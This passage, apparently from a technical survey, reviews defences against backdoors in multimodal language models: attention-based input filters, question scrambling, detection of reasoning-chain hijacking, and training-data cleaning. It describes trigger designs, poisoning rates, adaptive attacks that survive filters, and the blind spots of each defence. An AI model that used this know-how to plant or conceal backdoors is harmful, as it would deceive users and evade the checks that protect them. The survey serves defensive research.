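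The masking threshold is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues list 0.0001 in their settings, but their ablation supports 0.001. A head that spreads only 6% of its attention evenly over LLaVA's 576 visual tokens gives each of them just over 0.0001, so at the lower threshold CleanSight could be masking most of the image instead of a few trigger tokens. The choice of tokens still matters, because removing a random 90% of the visual tokens left the ASR at 99% or more.

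Half of the training examples in the main tests were poisoned, far more than most attackers could arrange. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* includes tests at lower rates in its appendix. With 10% or 1% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate after filtering was at most 2.7%, and at 0.1% no backdoor formed.

The appendix also reports nine tests against adaptive attackers, who trained the backdoor to keep the attention ratios normal, to keep the distance $d$ small, or to spread attention evenly over the image. With CleanSight running, the attack success rate was at most 7.4% in these tests. According to the appendix, a backdoor has to redirect attention to the trigger to work, so an attacker cannot hide the redirection without destroying the backdoor. All nine tests used the same model and dataset, which is weak evidence for such a general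 claim.

CleanSight needs access to the model's attention on every query, which rules out most models behind an API. For a new type of model, the defender also has to find the right layers. The appendix recommends blocking attention between image and text one layer at a time on clean questions and choosing a few layers from the point where the image starts to affect the answer.

### PurMM

PurMM also removes visual tokens that get too much attention, but it has no detection step and needs no clean set. It treats every input in the same way:

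1. Run the model once and average the attention weights over all heads in each layer. For visual token $j$ in a sequence of $T$ tokens, compute the average attention it gets from itself and later tokens:
$$v_j = \frac{1}{T-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{T}\bar{A}_{ij}.$$
2. In each layer, sort the visual tokens into clusters by $v_j$ and mark the cluster with the highest average.
3. Keep all the tokens marked in the deeper half of the layers. Of those marked only in the shallower half, keep the ones that are next to a token marked in the deeper half.
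4. Set the vectors of the remaining marked tokens to zero and run the model again.

In step 3, "keep" means keep on the list for removal. The step protects ordinary picture content that gets attention only in shallow layers.

Jiang and colleagues tested PurMM on models fine-tuned with LoRA, with 10% of the images poisoned. The trigger was a black square in the centre of the image, with sides one-sixteenth the length of the image's, and the attacker wanted the model to respond with a refusal. The last column shows performance on triggered images after filtering. ScienceQA and IconQA are VQA datasets scored by accuracy in percent, and Flickr30k is a captioning dataset scored by CIDEr.

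| Model and dataset | ASR before → after (%) | Clean utility before → after | Utility on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ScienceQA | 99.6 → 0.8 | 87.3 → 84.6 | 83.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, IconQA | 84.4 → 4.0 | 82.3 → 80.1 | 72.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Flickr30k | 83.0 → 5.4 | 71.2 → 66.2 | 65.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, ScienceQA | 97.5 → 8.5 | 97.9 → 90.3 | – |
| InternVL2.5-8B, IconQA | 93.1 → 31.5 | 97.2 → 93.9 | – |
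| InternVL2.5-8B, Flickr30k | 85.5 → 27.3 | 47.8 → 46.2 | – |

With PurMM, LLaVA usually answers correctly when given a triggered image. ZIP did much worse in the same tests, with 23.2% accuracy on triggered ScienceQA images. On InternVL, however, PurMM left more than a quarter of the attack in place on two of the three datasets.

Some token cluster always has the highest attention, so PurMM removes part of every image, including clean ones. This explains why clean utility fell in all six rows. Step 3 limits the damage. Jiang and colleagues report a CIDEr of 65.4 for triggered images on LLaVA with this step and 47.5 without it.

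PurMM was also tested against models trained with two or three triggers per image, which should spread the attention out. The ASR was still at most 3.6% on LLaVA with ScienceQA. This was an easier test than the one CleanSight faced, because the attack only added triggers and did not train the model to hide its attention.

### Scrambling the question

A model that follows a visual trigger mostly ignores the user's question. Rong and colleagues used this to design a test called Trap on Text. The defender keeps the image but replaces every token of the question with a random one from the model's vocabulary, then compares the model's answers to the original and randomized questions.

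The first comparison looks for a phrase of some minimum length that appears in both answers. If there is one, the second compares the model's confidence. At each step of an answer, the model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a probability $p_t^{(i)}$, and the entropy of these probabilities is high when the model is unsure:

$$H = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(-\sum_i p_t^{(i)}\log p_t^{(i)}\Big).$$

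When the question is turned into nonsense, a clean model's predictions become much less certain, so their average entropy rises. Trap on Text flags the input if the average entropy hardly changes.

Suppose someone asks how many giraffes are in a picture, and the model answers "I can't answer this question." If the defender scrambles the question and gets the same refusal with the same confidence, the image probably contains a trigger. Without a trigger, the model would probably have answered "Two" to the original question and something unrelated, with less confidence, to the scrambled one.

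Rong and colleagues tested patch and Blended triggers on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, using ScienceQA and IconQA. The attack success rate fell from at least 91% to at most 0.3% in all eight settings, and clean accuracy changed by at most 0.01 points. When only 1% of the training data was poisoned, the patch attack still succeeded 4.8% of the time and the Blended attack 1.7%. When the attacker used many paraphrases of the refusal instead of one fixed sentence, the attack still succeeded up to 4.5% of the time.

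The test needs the model's output probabilities, but not its attention, its weights or a clean set. The defender still has to choose the minimum phrase length and the entropy threshold, which is hard to do well without some clean examples. Trap on Text only detects triggered inputs, so the user gets no answer to them, whereas PurMM and CleanSight usually recover one.

All of these tests used VQA, where the answer depends heavily on the question. Captioning may be harder, because a model fine-tuned to write captions might describe the picture whatever the prompt says. Its two captions for a clean image could then share phrases and have similar confidence.

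### Learning where to cover the image

*SRD* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The program covers parts of an image and earns a higher reward when the resulting caption is fluent and fits the picture. It does not need to know the trigger.

SRD is only partly an inference-time filter, because Xu and colleagues use the learned masks to clean the fine-tuning data and then retrain the model. On captioning with OpenFlamingo-3B, the ASR after retraining was 3.6% for TrojVLM and 5.6% for Shadowcast, but 45.7% for the patch and 57.4% for Blended. Clean CIDEr averaged 91.8, compared with 103.9 without the defence. Like other ways of cleaning the training data, SRD does not help a defender who has only a finished checkpoint.

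### Backdoors in written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an attacker can put the backdoor in that reasoning. The model first interprets the image correctly, then writes something like "Wait, let me think" and reasons toward the attacker's answer. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested filters on four such attacks in *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*. The first author also led the work on CleanSight.

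They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random triggered input gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. CleanSight scored between 0.16 and 0.70, and often rated triggered inputs as less suspicious than clean ones. STRIP ranged from 0.40 to 0.97. CleanSight's results are evidence against the claim that a backdoor always leaves a visible trace in attention, at least in the layers and at the moment that CleanSight checks.

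The filter they propose, InertiaGuard, rests on the idea that a model that honestly changes its mind is uncertain while it does so, but a backdoored model recites a learned turn with confidence. After each sentence of the reasoning, the defender adds a prompt that makes the model choose an answer, and records the probability of each option. For the stretch of text between sentences $i$ and $j$, the score is

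$$\text{BI}(i,j) = \sum_{t\in(i,j]} H_t - \sum_o p_j(o)\log\frac{p_j(o)}{p_i(o)},$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy at token $t$ and $p_i(o)$ is the probability of option $o$ after sentence $i$. The first sum measures uncertainty and the second measures how far the model's choice moved.

Suppose the model gives option B a probability of 0.95 and option A 0.05, and a few sentences later the probabilities have swapped. The second sum is $0.95\log 19 - 0.05\log 19 \approx 2.65$. If the sentences in between have a total entropy of 6, the score is 3.35, which is unremarkable. If their total entropy is 0.4, the score is −2.25, which is suspicious.

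InertiaGuard uses only stretches with at least one token that depends strongly on the image, and it identifies these tokens by replacing the image with a black frame. It compares the lowest score in the whole chain with a threshold set on 50 clean chains from the same task. With a target false alarm rate of 5%, it detected an average of 97% of successful attacks on two datasets and 90% on two less familiar ones. When the attacker moved the model towards the false answer in several small steps, it detected 78%.

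To use InertiaGuard, the defender needs the model's output probabilities and must be able to run the model on edited text. Zhang, Wei and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which gives the reasoning and the image to another multimodal model. It did nearly as well on the first two datasets, with an AUROC of at least 0.96. On the two less familiar datasets, its AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.96, compared with 0.95 or more for InertiaGuard.

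The filters differ in what they require and what they do with a triggered input:

| Filter | Access needed on each query | Clean examples | Response to a triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel filters | The incoming image | None | Model answers from an altered image |
| CleanSight | Attention in a few layers, and the ability to mask tokens | 200 | Model answers without the masked tokens |
| PurMM | Attention in every layer, and the visual token vectors | None | Model answers again without the removed tokens |
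| Trap on Text | Output probabilities for two answers | None | Flag only |
| InertiaGuard | Output probabilities, including for edited text and images | 50 | Flag only |

### Blind spots

Text triggers are the largest gap in these defenses. In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025), a trigger word in the prompt worked every time on LLaVA and LlamaVision. Pixel filters change only the image, and PurMM and CleanSight remove only visual tokens, so the word stays in the prompt. CleanSight might still detect such a trigger if the word draws attention away from the image, since unusually low ratios also raise the distance. A defender should then block the query, because masking parts of the image would not help.

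Trap on Text has the opposite problem because it scrambles the whole question, including any trigger word. The backdoored model refuses the original question but answers the scrambled one differently, so the input looks clean. Rong and colleagues tested a trigger that combined a visual pattern with the word "banana", and the ASR fell to 4.5% or less. But without a defence, this attack succeeded only 32% of the time with the patch and 22% with Blended, so the test provides little evidence about whether Trap on Text would stop a backdoor that reliably needs the word.

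Triggers that cover the whole image are a problem for filters that remove a small region. Jiang and colleagues designed PurMM for small local triggers and tested it only on those. CleanSight worked better on whole-image triggers, leaving an attack success rate of at most 2.7% for Blended on LLaVA, although Blended needed a slightly lower masking threshold than the other attacks. Trap on Text does not depend on the trigger's size and left a 0% success rate for Blended in its main tests.

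Attacks that insert a phrase into an otherwise normal answer are harder to filter than attacks that replace the whole answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TrojVLM, which is trained to keep the rest of the answer faithful to the image, shifts attention only mildly. In tests by Yang and colleagues, 11.7% of TrojVLM attacks still succeeded with CleanSight and 50% with PurMM. Trap on Text may also miss these attacks. The inserted phrase would appear in the answers to both the original and the scrambled question, but the rest of the answer could become less certain when the question is scrambled, changing the average entropy enough for the input to pass.

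Checking the answer works better against inserted phrases. Tran and Nguyen adapted ONION, a filter for text models, to remove words that make a sentence much less probable. The phrase "bad model with backdoor injection" is unlikely in a caption about giraffes, so its words stand out. This filter cut TrojVLM's ASR from 98.2% to 1.8% and VLOOD's from 93.2% to 2.9%. It needs only the finished text, so it should work wherever the trigger is. It would not catch a false answer that reads naturally, such as a wrong number of giraffes.

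Filtering leaves the backdoor in the weights, so an attacker can adapt the input without retraining anything. In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), JPEG compression completely stopped a computed image trigger, but an attacker who accounted for the compression regained an attack success rate of 82.5% to 93%. The adaptive attackers in the CleanSight and PurMM tests changed how they trained the backdoor. A supplier who keeps a copy of the model could instead search for new inputs that activate the existing backdoor and pass the filter, but neither paper tested this.

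## Cleaning the fine-tuning data before or during training

Someone who controls the fine-tuning run can try to stop a backdoor from forming. The typical case is fine-tuning as a service, where a provider trains a model on examples its customers upload. The provider has all the training data but doesn't know which examples, if any, are poisoned.

### Believe Your Eyes

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, use the backdoored model itself to find the examples that poisoned it. (Rong also led the later work on Trap on Text.) Their method, Believe Your Eyes (BYE), relies on the same attention pattern as some inference-time filters: a patch trigger draws the model's attention to one small part of the image. The steps are:

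1. Fine-tune the model on all the data, including any poison.
2. Run the resulting model on every training example. In each layer $l$, take the attention that the first answer token pays to each of the $T$ visual tokens, average it over the heads, and scale the values $a_t$ so that they add up to 1. Compute the entropy, which is low when attention is concentrated:
$$H^{(l)} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \log a_t.$$
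3. In each layer, fit two bell curves to the entropies of all the examples. Keep the layer only if the curves are well separated, meaning that
$$\frac{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}} \ge 2,$$
where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their means and standard deviations.
4. Average each example's entropy over the layers kept, split the examples into two clusters, and delete the cluster with the lower entropy.
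5. Fine-tune again on the remaining examples.

Suppose an image has only four visual tokens. On a clean example, they might get attention of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 1.28. If the first token contains a trigger and the attention is instead 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17. With LLaVA's 576 tokens, the entropy can be as high as 6.36. If clean examples averaged 5.0 in some layer with a standard deviation of 0.4, and poisoned ones averaged 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the separation would be $1.5/0.64 \approx 2.3$, and BYE would keep that layer.

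Rong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data with a small black square. Across four datasets, BYE cut the attack success rate (ASR) on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 82.8% or more to 1.4% or less. On InternVL2.5-8B, the ASR after BYE was between 6.9% and 12.4%. Performance on clean inputs fell by at most 2.1 points.

The reported precision and recall imply that BYE deleted less than 1% of the clean examples in all eight cases. It missed up to a fifth of the poisoned examples, but the number missed does not predict the ASR. The ASR was 1.4% with about 200 of 1,000 poisoned captions left in LLaVA's Flickr30k data, but 7.2% with about two poisoned examples left in InternVL's satellite-image data.

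### Where low entropy is the wrong signal

All the triggers in those tests were patches. In *TCAP*, Liu, Fang and Cong (2026) tested BYE on whole-image triggers and newer models, again with 10% of the data poisoned, and BYE mostly failed. With the Blended trigger on LLaVA-NeXT-8B, their precision and recall figures imply that BYE deleted over 99% of the clean ScienceQA examples and kept 86% of the poisoned ones. After retraining, the model's accuracy was 0% and the ASR was 100%.

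This can happen because a model that spreads its attention evenly over $k$ tokens has an attention entropy of $\log k$. That is 1.39 for a patch that covers four tokens, but 6.36, the maximum, for a trigger that covers the whole image. The poisoned examples can then form the higher-entropy cluster, and BYE deletes the lower-entropy cluster, which contains the clean examples.

BYE also worked poorly against patch triggers on newer models. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it found 99.9% of the poisoned examples but also deleted about 65% of the clean ones. On LLaVA-NeXT, it found only 7.4% of the poisoned examples. These models may not concentrate their attention on a patch the way LLaVA-1.5 does.

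Liu, Fang and Cong's alternative, TCAP, also starts by training the model on the suspect data. It then measures how each attention head divides its attention among the system instructions, the image and the user's question. In a poisoned model, a few heads in the deeper layers shift attention from the instructions to the image when the trigger is present, while others do the reverse. TCAP selects heads whose attention on a minority of examples differs clearly from their attention on the rest, then combines those heads' votes to decide which examples to delete.

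With TCAP, the Blended attack's ASR was at most 6.2% in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, and 15.6% in the other. On ScienceQA, TCAP deleted at most about 1.4% of the clean examples for any of five image triggers. It also caught text triggers, which most inference-time filters miss. The ASR fell to 0% on all three models when the trigger was the prefix "Hello!", but was still 23.9% on InternVL2.5 when the trigger was a sentence structure.

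### Filtering before any training

BYE and TCAP both require an extra training run. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, avoid it by comparing the examples with each other, using public CLIP encoders. One of their six measures checks whether an example's text resembles the texts of similar images:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \cos\big(e(y_i), e(y_j)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{N}(i)$ holds the $k=10$ examples whose images are most similar to image $i$, and $e(y)$ is the vector for text $y$. If a photo of giraffes comes with a refusal while similar photos come with descriptions, $S$ is low. Other measures look for phrases that recur across the dataset. TraceGuard combines rankings based on all six and chooses for itself how much to delete.

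Across 19 attack set-ups, some of them on CLIP-style models, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In the worst case, it removed 16.2% of the clean examples. It also removed 5% to 10% of the examples in poison-free datasets from a single source, and 20% of those in a mixed poison-free dataset, so a deletion is not evidence that a customer is an attacker.

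Removing most of the poisoned examples does not always prevent a backdoor. Against an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poisoned examples, but after training the attack still succeeded about 94% of the time, as often as without the filter.

### Making a trigger harder to learn

A provider can also keep every example and change how the model is trained. *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents RobustIT, a method that freezes the vision encoder and the main layers of the language model. It trains only the layers that convert words to and from vectors and the adapter that connects the vision encoder to the language model. It also adds two constraints.

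The first is a penalty on the loss when small changes to the input alter the model's representation of it:

$$\|H(I)-H(A_v(I))\|^2 + \|E(x)-E(A_t(x))\|^2,$$

where $H$ is the adapter's output for image $I$ and $E$ is the embedding of question $x$. The function $A_v$ shifts the image's colours or mirrors it, and $A_t$ drops words or swaps in synonyms. A giraffe is still a giraffe in a mirror, but a trigger often depends on an exact pattern, so the penalty should favour ordinary content over triggers. A model could also satisfy it by learning to recognise the trigger in both versions, however, so the case for the penalty rests on test results.

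The second constraint switches off the half of the adapter's channels that respond most strongly, because triggers tend to cause unusually strong responses. RobustIT ranks the channels by a running average,

$$g \leftarrow \beta g + (1-\beta)\,b,$$

where $b$ is the measurement from the latest batch. With $\beta=1$, new measurements have no effect on the ranking. Yet this constraint alone still cut the ASR from 81.9% to 8.0%, close to the 7.0% at the recommended $\beta=0.9$. Some of the protection may therefore come from training with half the channels off, whichever they are. The first constraint alone left 3.3%, and the two together left 0.6%.

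Xun and colleagues tested the method against seven attacks on a version of Otter, an older model, built on a language model with about a billion weights. The attack success rate was at most 3.4% on Flickr30k and 1.1% on COCO, and training took 14% longer. Captions improved even when the data contained no poison, with CIDEr rising from 36.1 to 54.1 on Flickr30k. The method did more harm when Li and colleagues ran it against a poisoning attack called MP-Nav, where it cut the attack's success by 94.3 points but also cut clean performance by 36.8 points. TraceGuard cut the attack's success by 93.7 points and clean performance by 14.2 points.

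Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, train on two versions of each image. In the second version they mask, scramble or replace with noise a random patch that covers 1% to 5% of the area. Three terms join the ordinary loss:

- The first keeps the model's internal features similar for the two versions.
- The second penalises similar *outputs*, measured by the cosine similarity between the two sets of next-token probabilities.
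- The third penalises predictions whose entropy falls below a set floor, so that the model does not become overconfident.

The second term penalizes similarity between the model's word probabilities for the two versions of the image. Fang and colleagues reason that a backdoored model gives the attacker's answer with the same confidence even when the rest of the image changes, while normal answers vary a little. If the attacker's next word has a probability near 1 in both versions, the similarity is near 1 and the penalty is largest. If the probabilities of three candidate words in a normal caption change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the similarity is 0.82, so the penalty is smaller.

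But many words in a normal caption are just as predictable as the attacker's. After "in front", the next word is almost always "of", and the penalty applies to that word too. This may partly explain why OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score fell from 98.9 to 89.4 when there was no poison.

The protection was also weak. With 5% of the data poisoned, the ASR of six attacks on OpenFlamingo fell from at least 96.7% to between 27.1% and 58.6%, and results on Otter and BLIP-2 were similar. The Blended attack was the hardest to suppress on all three models, perhaps because its trigger covers the whole image and changing one small patch leaves most of it intact. The method roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

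### DiSP: correcting the poisoned answers

Wan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, keep the poisoned images and replace their answers. A diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. Because it learns from partly masked text, it can also cope with masked visual tokens, and masking the right ones disables the backdoor. Their method, DiSP, uses this to clean the model:

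1. Fine-tune on all the data, which plants any backdoor.
2. For each training example, estimate how much masking each visual token would change the model's first prediction:
$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta e_i^\top J_i^\top F J_i\,\Delta e_i, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top.$$
Here $\Delta e_i$ is the difference between the token's vector and the mask's, $J_i$ measures how the model's output scores respond to that token, and $p$ is the predicted probabilities.
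3. Mask the 30% or 50% of visual tokens with the highest scores, depending on the model, and let the backdoored model write a new answer.
4. Pair the new answer with the original, unmasked image, and fine-tune the backdoored model on these pairs.

Suppose the poisoned data contains a photo of giraffes with a trigger, and the answer paired with it is a refusal. With the trigger masked, the model describes the giraffes, and that description replaces the refusal. Step 4 then trains the model to answer normally when the trigger is visible. Min and colleagues also achieved a lasting repair for classifiers by training on the real trigger, but they had to know what it was, whereas DiSP only needs the trigger to be present in the data.

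Wan and colleagues tested three attack goals on two diffusion models, LLaDA-V and LaViDa. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from at least 90% to at most 1.5%, and accuracy on MMMU, a set of exam-style questions about images, fell by at most 0.3 points. With random masking or no masking, the ASR stayed at 88% or more.

They also compared DiSP with perfect filtering, in which they removed every poisoned example and fine-tuned again. On LLaDA-V, the forced-refusal attack still succeeded 95.0% of the time. They must have continued from the backdoored model, since a model trained only on the clean examples could not have learned the trigger. A provider who deletes poisoned examples should therefore restart from the weights saved before the first fine-tuning run.

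DiSP keeps every clean example but rewrites its answer. This did little harm in these tests because LLaDA-V had also written the original answers. If a customer uploaded X-rays with radiologists' reports, DiSP would replace the reports with the model's own, and the customer would lose much of what they wanted the model to learn, a loss that MMMU scores would not show.

### When more of the data is poisoned

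The Blended trigger appears in the tests of all these methods except TraceGuard. The last column gives the share of clean examples that each method deleted.

| Method | Model and data | Poisoning rate | ASR before → after (%) | Clean utility before → after | Clean examples deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYE | LLaVA-NeXT, ScienceQA | 10% | 96.0 → 100 | 89.2 → 0 (accuracy, %) | Over 99% |
| TCAP | LLaVA-NeXT, ScienceQA | 10% | 96.0 → 0.1 | 89.2 → 89.4 (accuracy, %) | About 0% |
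| RobustIT | Otter, Flickr30k | 1% | 90.6 → 0.8 | 34.5 → 38.7 (CIDEr) | None |
| Cross-view training | OpenFlamingo, COCO | 5% | 98.5 → 58.6 | 98.9 → 89.4 (CIDEr, unpoisoned data) | None |
| DiSP | LLaDA-V, image descriptions | 20% | 93.0 → 0.5 | 48.1 → 47.8 (MMMU, %) | None |

The defences can't be ranked because their poisoning rates differ too much. A higher rate should make defence harder for RobustIT and cross-view training, because every poisoned example trains the model to obey the trigger while the strength of the constraints stays fixed. Xun and colleagues report results at 1%, although their threat model allows up to 5%, and Fang and colleagues report results only at 5%. These results don't show how quickly either method weakens as the rate rises.

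Methods that search for a suspicious group work less well when little of the data is poisoned. Against the BadCLIP++ attack, TraceGuard left an ASR of 4% when 20% of the data was poisoned, but it missed the poison at all four rates tested below 5%. DiSP kept the ASR below 3% at every rate from 10% to 50%. Wan and colleagues suggest that more poison also gives DiSP more triggered images with corrected answers to learn from.

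### Why a finished checkpoint is different

These methods do little for someone who has only a finished checkpoint, because they need the poisoned examples, control over the training run, or both. DiSP comes closest because it repairs a model that already has a backdoor, but it needs images that contain the trigger. With only clean images, its last step would be ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, much like the perfect filtering that left 95% of the refusal attack intact.

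A dishonest supplier can leave the poisoned examples out of the training data it shares, so asking for that data does not solve the problem. A recipient who fine-tunes the checkpoint further can use these methods to keep new backdoors out, but the new data would not reveal an existing one.

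## Choosing between repair and filtering

Someone with a finished checkpoint can repair its weights, filter its inputs, or do both. Most papers compare a new repair with older repairs, or a new filter with older filters, so there is little direct evidence on which approach works better.

### A direct comparison

Yang and colleagues compared their repair method, OrthoPurify, with two filters, PurMM and CleanSight. They tested each defence on the same backdoored LLaVA-1.5-7B captioning models, using the same 512 triggered images and the same GPU. They ran the filters from their official code with default settings.

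| Defence | Patch: ASR (%) | TrojVLM: ASR (%) | Time per query (ms) | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 100 | 1,469 | – |
| PurMM | 0 | 50.0 | 4,692 | 219% |
| CleanSight | 0 | 11.7 | 2,202 | 50% |
| OrthoPurify | 0 | 0 | 1,469 | 0% |

All three stopped the patch attack, but only OrthoPurify stopped TrojVLM, which inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal caption. CleanSight's 11.7% is 60 of the 512 images. If every triggered image had that chance of getting through, an attacker who sent six would have about a 53% chance of succeeding at least once.

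The test covered only two attacks, both with a local image trigger, and did not report how the filters affected clean captions. It also comes from the OrthoPurify paper itself. Three of that paper's authors (Bojun Yang, Zhifang Zhang and Lei Feng) had also worked on CleanSight, so they knew how to set it up, but PurMM comes from another group.

CleanSight did worse in Yang and colleagues' tests than in its own paper, where Zhang and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% for TrojVLM on the same captioning dataset. Zhang and colleagues poisoned half of the training examples, while Yang and colleagues poisoned a tenth. A backdoor trained on fewer poisoned examples might disturb attention less. Zhang and colleagues found CleanSight almost as effective at lower poisoning rates, but they didn't test it against TrojVLM at those rates.

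### When repair becomes cheaper

Repair takes time once, and a filter takes time on every query. The number of queries after which repair has used less computing time in total is

$$N = \frac{\text{time for the repair}}{\text{time the filter adds per query}}.$$

OrthoPurify takes about 50 seconds. PurMM adds $4{,}692 - 1{,}469 = 3{,}223$ milliseconds per query, so its added time reaches 50 seconds after $N = 50{,}000/3{,}223 \approx 16$ queries. CleanSight adds 733 milliseconds per query, so its added time reaches 50 seconds after $N = 50{,}000/733 \approx 68$ queries.

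These figures leave out testing and calibration time. A defender has to test a repaired model before using it, which could easily take longer than 50 seconds. CleanSight needs a calibration run on 200 clean examples, which would take about five minutes if the model wrote a full caption for each. The conclusion holds despite these additions. Even if repair and testing took three hours, they would take less total time than CleanSight after about 14,700 queries and less than PurMM after about 3,400.

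For a busy service, filtering adds substantial GPU time. At the measured rates, CleanSight would add about 204 hours per million queries, and PurMM about 895. Part of this overhead may come from reading out the attention weights, because the fastest attention implementations never store them. Better engineering could therefore reduce it. For someone who wants to caption 50 photographs once, CleanSight takes slightly less GPU time than repair, even at the measured speed.

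### Older repairs and filters on the same backdoor

*Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* also tested both approaches, but with older methods. The backdoor was in the connector of PandaGPT, a model that accepts images, audio and text. The paper measured clean utility with SPICE, which checks whether a caption names the right objects, attributes and relations. The undefended model scored 0.185. The table shows results for attacks through images, and its last column gives the ASR when the attacker accounted for the filter.

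| Defence | Setting | Change in SPICE | ASR (%) | ASR, adaptive attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 20 epochs | +0.003 | 81.0 | – |
| Fine-Pruning | 30% pruned | −0.014 | 96.2 | – |
| Fine-Pruning | 40% pruned | −0.020 | 4.0 | – |
| JPEG compression | Quality 75 | −0.006 | 0 | 93.0 |
| Blurring | Medium strength | −0.011 | 0 | 97.5 |
| Fewer colour levels | 6 bits per channel | −0.007 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
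| Fewer colour levels | 4 bits per channel | −0.004 | 0 | 99.0 |

Several simple image filters reduced the attack success rate to 0% when the attacker did not expect filtering, while neither repair reached 0%. The filters lowered caption quality less than 40% pruning did, while fine-tuning slightly raised it. The filters lost nearly all of their protection once the attacker prepared images that would survive them. The paper did not test the repairs against an attacker who had prepared for them, so it doesn't show that they would have protected the model better.

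Fine-Pruning had a sharp threshold between 30% and 40% pruning, where the success rate of attacks through images fell from 96.2% to 4.0% while SPICE fell by only another 0.006. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can measure SPICE but not the attack success rate, so one willing to lose at most 0.015 in SPICE would have stopped at 30% and kept a working backdoor. Even at 40%, attacks succeeded 15% of the time through audio and 25% through text.

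The image filters would not protect audio or text inputs, whereas a successful repair of the connector would protect every kind of input that passes through it. The study did not include CleanSight, PurMM, OrthoPurify or RACER, so it is mainly evidence against relying on fine-tuning or simple image processing.

### The cost to a clean model

A defender usually doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor, so many of the models they treat will be clean. The defence has drawbacks and no benefit for those models.

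Papers often measure this loss of accuracy on backdoored models, which can be misleading. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) propose running the same defence on a twin, a model trained the same way but without the poison. They tested eight defences on CIFAR-10 classifiers with a patch backdoor. Seven lowered the twins' accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 points, and the eighth ruined most of the twins.

Xu and colleagues also found that a defence can appear to improve a model that was poorly trained. In a widely used benchmark, the training schedule for some attacks never lowers the learning rate, which leaves those models less accurate. Three defences based on fine-tuning raised the accuracy of backdoor-free counterparts trained on this schedule by an average of 1.84 points. With only the schedule changed, the same defences lowered accuracy by 0.78 points. A gain in accuracy after repair may therefore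 have more to do with how the model was originally trained than with the backdoor.

Two of the multimodal repair papers include tests on clean models:

| Repair | Clean model | VQA accuracy (%) | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACER | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.9 → 70.4 | 80.6 → 82.7 |
| RACER | Qwen2-VL-7B | 79.4 → 76.9 | 114.0 → 109.5 |
| RACER | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.4 → 75.8 | 85.9 → 90.0 |
| OrthoPurify | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.03 → 66.93 | 125.23 → 133.07 |
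| OrthoPurify | Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.24 → 85.87 | 67.61 → 70.07 |

(For OrthoPurify, the VQA and captioning scores come from separately fine-tuned models.)

RACER lowered accuracy on visual question answering (VQA) by about 2.5 points on all three models. Wei and colleagues used only 300 questions, so chance could explain part of any one drop, but it probably doesn't explain three similar ones. OrthoPurify improved three of the four models it was tested on and lowered the fourth's score by 4.1 points.

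In four of the five VQA tests, the clean model lost more points than the backdoored models did on average. RACER, for example, lowered the scores of backdoored Qwen2.5-VL models by 0.1 points on average and the score of the clean one by 2.6. A defender who expects most of their models to be clean should plan for the larger loss.

### False alarms in 10,000 queries

How much a filter hurts performance on clean inputs depends on how often it flags them by mistake and what it does with those it flags. CleanSight's 99th-percentile threshold should flag about 1% of clean queries.

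Suppose a service answers 10,000 visual questions, and one of the images contains a trigger. The filter flags about 100 of the 9,999 clean queries and probably the triggered one too. Only about one flag in 100 is a real attack, so a flag alone is weak evidence that a user is malicious. A person who spent a minute on each flagged query could check them all in less than two hours.

If the filter blocks flagged queries, about 100 ordinary users get no answer. If the model is right 70% of the time, the service loses about 70 correct answers. If the filter instead masks the suspicious visual tokens, those users still get an answer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, masking every clean input lowered VQA accuracy by 9 to 14 points, so masking 100 inputs would lose about 9 to 14 correct answers. Wan and colleagues found a similar drop in diffusion language models, which kept about 89% to 91% of their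 performance with 45% of the visual tokens masked.

The real false alarm rate may be higher than 1%. With only 200 clean examples, the two or three most unusual ones largely determine the 99th percentile. In 18 tests by Zhang and colleagues, CleanSight flagged between 0% and 8% of clean inputs, with an average of about 3%. The table shows what this means for the 10,000 queries:

| False alarm rate | Clean queries flagged | Correct answers lost by blocking | Correct answers lost by masking |
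|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 70 | 9–14 |
| 3% | 300 | 210 | 27–42 |
| 8% | 800 | 560 | 72–112 |

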